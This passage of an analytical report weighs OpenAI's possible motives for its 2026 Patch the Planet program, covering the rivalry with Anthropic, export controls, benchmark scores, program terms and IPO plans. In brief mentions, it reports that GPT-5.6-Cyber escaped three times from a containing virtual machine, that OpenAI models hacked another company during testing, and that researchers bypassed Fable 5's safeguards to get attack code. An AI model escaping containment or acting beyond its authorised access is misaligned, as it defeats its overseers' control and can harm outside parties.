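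The choice of projects is compatible with either motive, attracting attention or improving security. A company that cared mainly about attention would favour famous names, and cURL, Python and Go are among the most famous open-source projects. But a flaw in any of them can also affect a very large number of users, which is the reason OpenAI gives for choosing widely used software. The first group also included freenginx and NATS, which would impress few people outside the field.

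The first premise also needs examining, because good works do not always improve a company's image. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reports three experiments on how consumers respond to good works by companies with bad reputations. The companies' image improved when their motives seemed sincere, did not improve when the motives seemed ambiguous, and got worse when they seemed insincere. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2015) found that good works can lead consumers to think a company's products perform better, but the effect weakens when they suspect self-interest.

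If maintainers and security buyers react in the same way, articles that point to a hidden motive reduce the benefit OpenAI supposedly wanted. A company that wanted only goodwill would have had some reason to keep its free help separate from its products, but OpenAI announced them on the same day. This is modest evidence that goodwill wasn't its only aim, though the company may simply have wanted one large launch.

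One commercial benefit, however, does not depend on OpenAI seeming sincere. Patch the Planet uses the same kind of tools that OpenAI wants companies to adopt, so each accepted fix shows potential customers that the tools can find real problems, even if those customers are cynical about OpenAI's motives. This is probably the best version of Servan's "signal to the market". But it describes an effect rather than a motive, since the fixes would send the same signal if OpenAI had thought only of the maintainers.

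Rivalry with Anthropic cannot fully explain OpenAI's spending on open-source security either. Earlier in 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a joint $12.5 million investment with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to help open-source projects cope with the surge in AI-generated vulnerability reports. OpenAI gained no obvious advantage over Anthropic from a fund they both paid into, but it could still have had competitive reasons for adding its own program a few months later.

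### Serving the sponsor and the users

Patch the Planet can serve both OpenAI and maintainers, who benefit from a correct patch whatever OpenAI's motives are. OpenAI's wish to look good also gives it a reason to do the work well, since maintainers who find the reports useless and reject the patches will give it little credit.

This reply is right about the value of any particular patch, but the two interests can still diverge. Finding a large number of bugs makes good publicity but may mean more work for maintainers. An obscure library may need help more than a famous one but earn OpenAI less attention. Maintenance also continues after the press loses interest.

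OpenAI's motive therefore matters most for how long the program will last. Servan raises that question in the same paragraph as the jab at Anthropic but doesn't connect the two. If OpenAI is paying mainly to make a point against Anthropic, it has less reason to continue once it has made that point. It has a reason to keep paying after the press coverage ends if it wants the software it depends on to be secure, or wants maintainers as long-term users of its tools.

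## Reports that tied the launch to Anthropic and to governments

BeGeek saw a small jab at Anthropic in the launch but gave no evidence for it. WIRED, Axios, Techzine and the analyst firm Constellation Research connected the launch to a US government order that had left Anthropic without its two newest models for ten days when OpenAI announced Patch the Planet. These reports suggest that, besides goodwill, OpenAI gained better standing with governments and room to compete while its rival was in trouble.

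### From Mythos to the end of the export controls

The main events, in order, were these:

- April 2026: Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model through Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security teams, which Willison called "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".
- May: OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the subject of Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), and announced Daybreak.
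- 2 June: President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could show the government powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June: The government imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic switched them off.
- 22 June: OpenAI launched Patch the Planet and its other security products. On the same day the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI-assisted attacks.
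- 26 June: The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI began a limited preview of its next model, GPT-5.6, having agreed to a government request to hold back the full release.
- 30 June: The government lifted the controls on Anthropic, which restored access the next day.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department's order barred foreigners from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban extended to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it cut off access to both models for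 everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the lapse was minor because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough to test.

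To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls in a letter that Reuters saw, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity.

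### What the four outlets thought OpenAI gained

Techzine and Constellation Research saw a market opening for OpenAI. Techzine described the company as "unburdened by the dispute" between Anthropic and the government, and so free to take the next step. SiliconANGLE similarly remarked that the timing was notable. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* mentioned the sidelined models near the top and wrote that the new state of cybersecurity could be "a big opportunity" for OpenAI. The Techzine and Constellation Research articles are analysis, and neither contains an interview or cites anyone at OpenAI on Anthropic's troubles.

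Constellation Research had a second reason for expecting a gain. Several security companies had discussed AI's effects on their business on investor calls, and the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks had said that Mythos increased demand. If fear of AI-assisted attacks makes companies spend more on security, OpenAI can benefit whether or not Anthropic's models are on sale. But this reasoning applies mainly to products that companies pay for. Constellation Research gave Patch the Planet one entry, at the end of its list of launches, and did not explain what free help for volunteers would add to the opportunity.

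WIRED presented the launch as a direct contest with Anthropic. Its full headline, which appears in Trail of Bits' list of press coverage, says OpenAI is starting the program "as It Takes on Anthropic's Mythos". WIRED interviewed Matin and Guido, so it had a better chance than other outlets to ask about motive. But the details it reported beyond the companies' own posts, such as the subsidised use of Codex Security, concern the size of the effort. OpenAI could be spending heavily to compete with Anthropic, to make a serious attempt to help, or both.

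Axios published two articles. The first, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, draws on OpenAI's blog post and says the race to equip defenders is heating up while Anthropic "remains in limbo". It covers Patch the Planet in a single bullet point near the end.

The follow-up, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), asked why OpenAI could release a model about as strong as Mythos when Anthropic could not. Neither the White House nor OpenAI replied to Axios. The article cited reports that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had contributed to the order. If those reports are right, OpenAI benefited because officials tolerated it more readily than they tolerated Anthropic. Axios did not settle on a cause, and it did not suggest that OpenAI had earned this tolerance by helping open-source projects.

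Differences in access explain some of the contrast. The Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, a model on general sale, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders it had vetted. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted partners. And GPT-5.5 stayed on general sale, although Anthropic said that model could find the same flaws.

The contrast soon weakened. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary.

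OpenAI was therefore "unburdened" for only a few days after the launch. It was still less affected than Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models that customers were already using, whereas OpenAI only delayed one. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended in early July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI clearance, because the executive order of 2 June rules out requiring a licence to release a model.

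### What the timing can prove

The export controls cannot explain why OpenAI created Patch the Planet, because Trail of Bits finished its week at cURL before the order came. OpenAI had also recruited more than 25 security companies for its partner program, which it could hardly have done from scratch in ten days.

OpenAI's reason for launching on 22 June is harder to judge, because the date fits two explanations. OpenAI might have hurried the announcement to take advantage of Anthropic's difficulties, or it might have kept to a date set in May. Evidence of a changed schedule would help to decide between them, as would testimony from someone involved or a sales offer aimed at organisations that had just lost Mythos 5. Techzine, Constellation Research and Axios reported none of these.

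"Sidelined" also overstates Anthropic's absence. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview, the model with which Glasswing began in April. Anthropic said on 12 June that access to its other models would continue.

There is better evidence that OpenAI used a gap left by Anthropic, but it predates the export controls and concerns banks. Anthropic itself had chosen to keep Mythos from most organisations. In late May or early June, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, warned that British banks still could not use it to test their own systems. The following week, OpenAI gave nine major UK banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI opens cyber AI model to major UK banks*. Cyber Daily's *Japanese and UK banks look to OpenAI as Anthropic denies Mythos access* (2026) reported on 2 June that OpenAI had also made offers to Japanese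 banks.

EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos* described a possible long-term gain for OpenAI, since the company that first gives banks access as they build AI into their security work may become their lasting partner. The reports about the banks identify customers who wanted Anthropic's product, could not get it, and received an offer from OpenAI, which makes it more believable that OpenAI would take advantage of Anthropic's absence in June. But a bank that pays for software is very different from a volunteer who maintains a free library, and no comparable account exists of an open-source project that turned to OpenAI because it could not get Mythos.

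Anthropic's trouble could also hurt its competitors. *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, described a common worry that American companies would become more cautious about releasing models and fall behind Chinese ones. OpenAI would lose ground too. Its GPT-5.6 was already under government limits when the controls on Anthropic ended.

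### Glasswing and Patch the Planet compared

Techzine treated Project Glasswing and OpenAI's program as close equivalents, but the two programs give open-source projects rather different things. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's contribution as up to $100 million in credits for using its models, plus $4 million in donations. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two open-source security initiatives, received $2.5 million of the donations, and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts log4j, received $1.5 million.

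| | Project Glasswing | Patch the Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Main offer | access to a restricted Mythos model | security engineers who work with maintainers |
| Credits and other support | up to $100 million in usage credits across the whole effort | part of OpenAI's $17 million for open-source security |
| Donations announced with the program | $4 million to open-source bodies | none |
| Tools for maintainers | Mythos Preview, for selected participants | ChatGPT Pro, credits for OpenAI's models and conditional access to Codex Security |

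Anthropic's $100 million and OpenAI's $17 million are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, and Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as open-source groups, while OpenAI's money is for open-source security alone. Both sums include credits, which cost each company less than their face value because it sets the price of its own models. OpenAI has not published what it pays Trail of Bits, so outsiders cannot tell how much the engineers' time costs.

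The form of the help may matter more to maintainers than the amount. A credit lets a project run a powerful model, but someone still has to check the results. cURL's team had to check 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner sent it in November. A donation can pay for people for years, if the foundation that receives it can find suitable ones. Patch the Planet supplies experienced engineers immediately, but usually for a week at a time.

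OpenAI's offer of labour therefore addresses Stenberg's complaint about workload more directly than model credits do. This is some evidence for OpenAI's stated reason, because a company that only wanted to match Anthropic's announcement could have offered credits without arranging engineers. OpenAI might also have chosen engineers to make its program stand out. It argued that fixing flaws was now harder than finding them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* points out that Anthropic had recently said much the same thing.

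OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to a $12.5 million investment in open-source security. The investment is much smaller than Glasswing's credits but about three times Anthropic's separate donations.

### The CyberGym scores

Much of the talk about a contest with Mythos came from two CyberGym scores, 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios used the comparison to ask why Washington had treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently, and The Decoder put it in a headline.

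Axios wrongly called CyberGym an "internal" benchmark. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created it and published it in 2025. It contains 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main test, a model receives a description of a known flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt succeeds if the input makes the old version fail but not the repaired one.

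The gap between the two models is 1.8 percentage points, or about 27 tasks if both companies ran the full set. Small differences in method could explain that. A model's score can depend on the software that lets it run commands, the number of attempts it gets, and the time or computing power it is allowed. Unless one tester ran both models under the same conditions, the result is better evidence that the models are close than that OpenAI's is ahead.

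OpenAI also reported results for ExploitGym and for SEC-bench Pro, which tests longer searches for flaws, but The Decoder's table has no Mythos scores for either. On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8%, against 63.1% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder wrote that the new model "leads on all key cybersecurity benchmarks, according to OpenAI", but on two of the three the comparison was only with OpenAI's own earlier work. Eight days later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model.

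An outside test from the spring also found that the two companies' models performed similarly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had the models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. A difference of one run in ten is very small, and both companies had newer models by June.

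This is weak evidence about patching. A maintainer opening a bug report doesn't know whether the flaw is real or what it is, but in CyberGym the flaw is always real and the model is given a rough idea of it. The test also ends once the model triggers the flaw, so the model never has to write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else, or persuade a maintainer to accept it. A model with a higher score will probably be better at confirming reported flaws, which is useful in triage, but it could also produce more findings for people to deal with.

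The scores also bear on OpenAI's motive. In the text of its launch post, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5-Cyber only with GPT-5.5, but The Decoder attributed the comparison with Mythos to OpenAI. The Mythos figure may have come from a chart in the post. If so, OpenAI did invite readers to compare it with Anthropic on launch day, and there is slightly more evidence for BeGeek's "jab" than the general rivalry. But the comparison concerned a restricted model, not the free help for maintainers.

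### Agreements with governments

In the same post, OpenAI said it had set up Trusted Access for Cyber partnerships in the previous month with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Axios also listed Poland. The Decoder counted the UK among these partners, but OpenAI described its work with the UK separately, as a growing partnership on cybersecurity and model testing. OpenAI did not say in the post whether governments pay for access or, apart from ENISA, which agencies receive it.

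Anthropic's absence could have helped OpenAI most in reaching the agreements, because the export controls applied specifically to foreigners. Axios reported that access to Mythos had been a major subject at the G7 summit the week before. OpenAI could offer allied governments a comparable model while Anthropic could not lawfully give them Mythos 5. But "the past month" began in late May, so OpenAI may have concluded some of these agreements, or begun negotiating them, before the order.

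OpenAI had been talking to US officials about its approach to cybersecurity, "including today's announcements" and its preparations for future models. Before releasing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, it had tested them with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. It was also helping two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, carry out the executive order.

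OpenAI said it had discussed its security launches, including Patch the Planet, with the government alongside the models it hoped to release next. This is the best evidence in the launch material that OpenAI cared about its official standing. The free program gave it something generous to show officials who worried about what its models could do. But any company would probably brief the government before releasing a powerful security model, and OpenAI did not claim that the program had a special part in the talks. The program also did not win OpenAI an exemption, since Axios reported within three days that the same two White House offices had asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

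### How helping defenders supports the release of strong models

OpenAI has a reason to want official trust that goes beyond selling security tools. It wants to release its strongest models, and governments fear that attackers will use them. Its public case for wide access can be set out in three steps:

1. Attackers will soon have models that are good at finding flaws.
2. Defenders who get such models first can repair their software before the attackers arrive.
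3. Companies should therefore give defenders early and wide access to their best models.

The Five Eyes agencies supported the first step in a statement published on the day of the launch, warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking ability to become widely available within the year even if AI companies tried to restrict it. The shared date made the launch look timely, but it is not evidence that OpenAI and the agencies coordinated. Constellation Research quoted the warning at length beside OpenAI's news and did not suggest that they had.

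Patch the Planet gives OpenAI examples for the second step. Each accepted fix is a case of a strong model helping to protect people, which OpenAI can cite when a government asks why such models should be available. The critical PHP flaw that OpenAI reported in October is especially useful because Calif found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the generation whose release the White House had asked OpenAI to limit in June.

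OpenAI had already made the same argument in its own defence. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company accepted the delay of GPT-5.6 but objected to "this kind of government access process" as a long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI itself picks the customers for GPT-5.5-Cyber, so its objection was to the government making that choice.

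The program's results only partly support the third step. Trail of Bits is a specialist firm with vetted access, and its engineers checked the models' findings before passing them on. Their success is a good argument for giving strong models to skilled defenders, but a weaker one for a general release, which would also reach attackers and people who send maintainers unchecked reports. Anthropic could cite the same fixes in defense of Glasswing, where it also chose who could use the model.

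In July 2026 news organisations reported that OpenAI's own models had hacked another company during testing. *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* dismissed the alarm as part of a long campaign to attract investors and favourable regulation. One opinion piece cannot show that coverage of OpenAI's security work became more sceptical overall. Such an incident makes official trust more valuable to OpenAI and harder to earn. It would also give the company a stronger reason to keep funding visible defensive work, even after Anthropic's models had returned to the market.

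## OpenAI's terms and products as evidence of a commercial motive

OpenAI sells the same kind of tools that the Patch the Planet engineers use, so the program could also bring in money. Maintainers may become regular users, and accepted fixes may persuade companies to buy. OpenAI may also improve its products by watching experts use them, and the program gives it good work to show investors before a share sale. Its terms and product pages contain some evidence about each of these gains, but not enough to establish what its managers intended.

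### Six months of free tools

Each participating project receives ChatGPT Pro, a paid subscription that includes Codex. It also gets conditional access to Codex Security and credits for OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models. Trail of Bits says the subscription lasts six months, and WIRED reported the same period for Codex Security.

OpenAI had been offering maintainers much the same package since March, as The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro* describes. A post on a practitioner's blog, *Codex Open Source Fund* (2026), puts the API credits at up to $25,000 per project, from a fund of $1 million. OpenAI could therefore give away subscriptions without Patch the Planet, so wanting to recruit maintainers as users doesn't by itself explain why it paid for engineers.

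The engineers make a free user more likely to become a long-term one. A maintainer who receives only a subscription has to work out how to use it. Guido told WIRED that the engineers spent about half their time finding bugs and the other half customising agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) to suit each project's code. They then left the agents behind and taught the maintainers to use them.

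Guido also described the program as an effort to help open-source developers "see the benefits and not just the downsides of AI coding tools". Codex is one of those tools, so achieving that aim would help OpenAI's business. But Guido heads Trail of Bits, and OpenAI's own Matin gave WIRED a different reason, saying the company wanted to "offset costs, whether it's tokens or people power".

OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* govern the offer that began in March. Neither company states in its launch post whether Patch the Planet participants accept the same terms, but the benefits match, so these terms are the best available guide. They do not require participants to subscribe after the free period, use Codex exclusively or advertise OpenAI. On its page describing the offer, *Codex for Open Source*, OpenAI tells developers to code in whatever tools they prefer and names several alternatives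 to Codex. The API credits are less neutral, since they are for projects that use Codex in work such as reviewing pull requests.

The terms let OpenAI withdraw any benefit for any reason, and change or end the offer at any time. A project that builds its release process around Codex could therefore lose free access before the six months are over.

Neither the launch posts nor the terms give a price for continuing. ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month when OpenAI introduced it in December 2024. If one maintainer on each of the 72 codebases that Trail of Bits later listed kept a subscription at that price, OpenAI would receive about $173,000 a year, roughly 1% of the $17 million it has committed to open-source security. API charges would add to this, depending on how much work each project automated. Even with several subscriptions per project, maintainers' payments would take many years to cover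 the cost. OpenAI would gain more if maintainers influenced the far larger number of developers at companies that use their software, but there is no evidence yet that they do.

Projects could easily keep using some of what the engineers leave behind if they switched to another supplier. Tests run without a language model, as do fuzzing harnesses, which feed a program odd inputs. The scanner at python.org is zizmor, Trail of Bits' own open-source tool, which doesn't depend on OpenAI either. Trail of Bits also recommends that projects write AGENTS.md, a plain-text file that lists the documents models should consult. A rival's model can read it too. Codex Security can export its findings in SARIF, a standard format for scanner results, according to OpenAI.

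The customised agents are harder to move to another product. Trail of Bits' engineers relied heavily on /goal, a Codex feature that sets a model working towards an objective, and a project would have to adapt and retest such instructions. In July, OpenAI published the code for a command-line version of Codex Security under an open licence. It included thirteen sets of instructions for finding particular kinds of flaw, according to *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, a post on a personal blog. Anyone may reuse these with another model. But OpenAI still decides who can use the scanner, as The Next Web's *OpenAI ‘open-sourced’ its AI security scanner. The scanner is still locked up* (2026) points out. A project that lost access would still have the command-line program, but not the part that finds flaws.

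The first projects joined in June and their free subscriptions run out around December 2026, so it is too early to know how many maintainers will pay. Some may be able to delay that decision by applying for a larger offer of subsidised access that OpenAI announced in September.

### Accepted fixes as proof for paying customers

OpenAI has more to gain from companies than from maintainers. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that most of its revenue comes from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Those customers rarely publish the flaws in their own code, but a fix in an open-source project is public. Anyone can read the change and see that an independent maintainer accepted it, which makes it unusually good sales material.

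OpenAI began to use its open-source findings this way on the day of the launch. Much of its *Patch the Planet* post is about Daybreak security work separate from the free help for maintainers. This work included finding a 23-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a Firefox flaw that Mozilla patched two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Contestants then withdrew five of the six registered attempts on Firefox. In the companion *Daybreak* post, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access and Codex Security as the starting point for most defenders, citing findings in Firefox, Safari, FreeBSD and other widely used software.

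Patch the Planet is less visible in the two sales announcements that followed. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), published on 10 August, announced an expansion of the partner program for security vendors and consultancies. It ends by inviting organisations to contact their security provider or OpenAI's sales team. It never mentions Patch the Planet, though it makes the same argument that finding flaws is not enough.

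The partner program also resembles Patch the Planet. Consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG use OpenAI's restricted models on a client's systems, check the findings and help with repairs. Trail of Bits does much the same for open-source projects. Patch the Planet's results are therefore better evidence for the partners' combination of models and experts than for Codex Security alone, whose findings a customer's own developers would have to check.

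On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) offered $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support to organisations with small security budgets, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build its models into their products. OpenAI aims for recipients to use up the $1 billion within six months. A utility that adopts the tools will then have to decide whether to pay for them, like a maintainer whose subscription has expired, but the utility has a budget and may well do so. OpenAI's announcement again does not mention Patch the Planet.

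The clearest link between the free program and the products is on OpenAI's Daybreak page. By October, OpenAI was presenting Patch the Planet there as part of an "agentic defense loop", along with Codex Security, its security models and its partners' products. The $1 billion offer appeared at the top. Further down, under the heading "What defenders have achieved", OpenAI gave the number of patches that open-source maintainers had accepted, then invited readers to "Put Daybreak to work".

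Even so, OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated those numbers as an important sales tool. The October page still listed 143 accepted patches, the same figure as in August, while Trail of Bits' own tracker stood at 472 by November. If OpenAI had relied on the figure for marketing, it would have had good reason to update it.

There is also no evidence that the fixes have won customers. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, showing that revenue from businesses grew by 32% from June to July, compared with 20% for overall annualised revenue. This growth followed the launch of Patch the Planet, but it covers everything OpenAI sells to companies, and Friar did not attribute it to security work. A customer's statement that Patch the Planet had influenced a purchase would be much better evidence.

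### What OpenAI can learn from the work

OpenAI might also use the program to improve its models and products. The code is already public, but records of expert judgment are scarcer. When a Trail of Bits engineer rejects a false finding, lowers a severity rating or rewrites a patch to suit a maintainer, OpenAI could use the correction to train its models.

Whether OpenAI may train its models on such material depends on which service people use. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains the rules for individual accounts, and OpenAI's *Your data* covers the API.

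| Use of OpenAI's tools | May OpenAI train on the content? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex on an individual account | yes, unless the user opts out |
| API | no, unless the customer opts in |
| Codex Security for maintainers | the program terms do not settle it |
| Trail of Bits' own work with the models | depends on its agreement with OpenAI, whose terms are not public |

The free ChatGPT Pro subscription is a personal benefit under the program terms, so the rule for individual accounts presumably applies to it. Opting out affects only new conversations, so a maintainer who pastes a private vulnerability report into ChatGPT before opting out has allowed OpenAI to train on it. A model wouldn't necessarily reveal the flaw later, but projects that practise coordinated disclosure have a good reason to opt out first. OpenAI doesn't train on API prompts and responses by default, but it may keep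 them in logs that it uses to detect abuse.

It is less clear which training rule applies to Codex Security. OpenAI's *Codex Security* explains that the tool scans a connected project commit by commit (a commit is a recorded change to the code) and builds up context about the project. The tool runs through Codex, which would suggest that the rule for individual accounts applies, but the program terms allow OpenAI to attach further conditions to the scanner. The terms contain nothing specific about training. Under them, OpenAI has no duty to keep confidential what maintainers write when they apply, but this clause does not cover the flaws that engineers later find.

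A company can learn from users without training a model on their data, by noticing where they have trouble and changing the product. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* credits outside testers with improving how users give the scanner information about their code. It also reports that noise fell by 84% over repeated scans of one codebase. In June, OpenAI attributed the updated plug-in to lessons from "internal and customer usage". The company very likely learned something from engineers who were using its newest models full time and reporting the results.

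Learning has two weaknesses as a motive for the whole program, though. Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases before the launch, so 19 more projects added little volume, however valuable the engineers' corrections were. OpenAI also can't keep all the lessons to itself. Trail of Bits has published a report on its /goal techniques, including the prompts, and two plug-ins that help agents write patches and check that a fix has not broken something else. Anthropic's engineers can read these and study the accepted patches.

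### A good record before a share sale

WIRED mentioned in its launch report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for initial public offerings. It mentioned this to explain why the two would keep competing, not to suggest that OpenAI had created Patch the Planet for investors. Still, a company that expects questions about the dangers of its technology might want a record of using it to protect people.

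OpenAI's plans for an IPO developed over several months:

- On 8 June, two weeks before the launch, it announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had not decided on timing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).
- In September, Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he told Fortune, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".
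- In November, Brockman said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027.
- On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both targets because investors showed less interest than it expected.

Because the June filing is confidential, outsiders can't check whether it mentions Patch the Planet. OpenAI will have to publish a version before it sells shares to the public. If OpenAI describes the program in that version as a way to win customers or reduce legal and political risk, that would be far better evidence of a commercial purpose than the dates are.

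Altman's comment does support part of the argument, since it shows that OpenAI considers public concern about safety relevant to a share sale. But those concerns went well beyond software flaws. Estrada connects the delay with the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, and fixing a few hundred bugs would do little to address that warning. The program is also tiny compared with the company, whose whole $17 million commitment to open-source security is less than 1/70,000 of the valuation it was seeking. Investors may value a good reputation, but they have bigger concerns, including whether OpenAI can make a profit.

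### What the program costs OpenAI

OpenAI pays Trail of Bits an undisclosed sum and gives the firm unmetered access to its models. WIRED reported that 25 engineers took part in the opening five-day sprint, which makes 125 working days of expensive specialist time. Guido said the funding and access would let the firm continue in the long term. The $17 million also covers other work, so it isn't the cost of this program alone.

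Matin's figure of 20 trillion subsidised tokens covers all subsidised use of Codex Security, on both private and open-source code, since the tool's research preview began earlier in 2026. WIRED did not report how much went to each. The subsidy would total $20 million for every dollar that a million tokens cost OpenAI, so it could easily exceed the open-source commitment. But software companies often give away a new product while they test it. The tokens used on private code were an ordinary investment in future customers, so they are not evidence for or against the generosity of Patch the Planet.

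Trail of Bits' fees aren't public, so outsiders can't compare the program's costs and gains precisely. The program is small beside the $1 billion offer, which itself consists partly of charges OpenAI is waiving. It could be worthwhile commercially if it helped to win a few large customers, but it is also cheap enough for a company of OpenAI's size to fund without expecting a return. The cost is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motive, though it does make volunteer maintainers' subscriptions an unlikely source of profit.

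### What Trail of Bits gains

Trail of Bits receives paid work, access to the models and a lot of publicity. Guido told WIRED that it was "so rare" for the firm to have the chance to work on open-source security at this scale. Its engineers also spread the firm's own tools, such as zizmor, which they installed at python.org. The tools are free, but they show potential clients what the firm can do, as do the reports it publishes about the work. One report describes how GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped three times from a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to contain it.

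Guido's interview on Risky Bulletin, which the firm sponsored, served the same purpose. The episode page ends with the firm's slogan, "We don't just fix bugs, we fix software". The arrangement was not improper, and Guido knows the program better than almost anyone. But a sponsored interview is also an advertisement for the firm, and it cannot replace an outside assessment of whether OpenAI's motives are good.

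### Control over who patches shared software

Some of what OpenAI could gain is hard to measure in money. *OpenAI Wants to Be the Patch Layer for the Internet* (2026), an unsigned post on the small San Diego blog Forest SD, argues that the company wants "patch authority", a lasting place in how the world repairs its software. The blog has no particular standing in the security field, and the post contains no original reporting, so the claim rests entirely on the post's reasoning.

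The post bases its argument on a point Trail of Bits also makes, that fixing bugs is now harder than finding them. According to the post, whoever provides the tools for fixing bugs learns how each project operates, and the project then can't easily leave. A few AI companies could end up influencing which flaws get attention and which defenders have the best models. The post calls the free subscriptions and credits "ecosystem seeding". It also praises Patch the Planet for respecting human review, and recommends that maintainers accept the help but keep their authority and make sure they can move their workflows elsewhere.

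So far, OpenAI has had little authority over the patches themselves. Maintainers decide what to merge. Go's maintainers asked for reports without patches, and aiohttp's wrote their own fixes. Projects could also keep using most of the tests and documents if they switched to another supplier. The concern is more convincing about access, because OpenAI decides who may use its strongest security models and can withdraw the free tools.

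OpenAI has also begun to coordinate the response to serious flaws. In October, it wrote that it had "led a coalition" for two months to deal with critical vulnerabilities in PHP. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while companies including Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. Both companies belong to OpenAI's partner program. Including them made sense because Wiz had found the flaws independently and Cloudflare protects many websites. But a security vendor that learns of a dangerous flaw first can protect its customers first. If OpenAI often leads such efforts, it will have a say in which companies learn of flaws early, even when it writes none of the patches.

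OpenAI also has a say, with Trail of Bits, in which projects get help. Maintainers who want a week of engineering from Patch the Planet have to apply and wait to be selected. Anthropic's donations went to open-source foundations, according to the Linux Foundation, and those foundations can set their own priorities.

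## Maintainers' testimony and the count of bugs fixed

At the launch, OpenAI promised that Patch the Planet would reduce the burden on maintainers, "not add to it". The favourable coverage repeated this promise, but in June only the first week's results were available to check it. By November, maintainers had described their experience and Trail of Bits had published a running count of reports and fixes.

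### The statements Trail of Bits published

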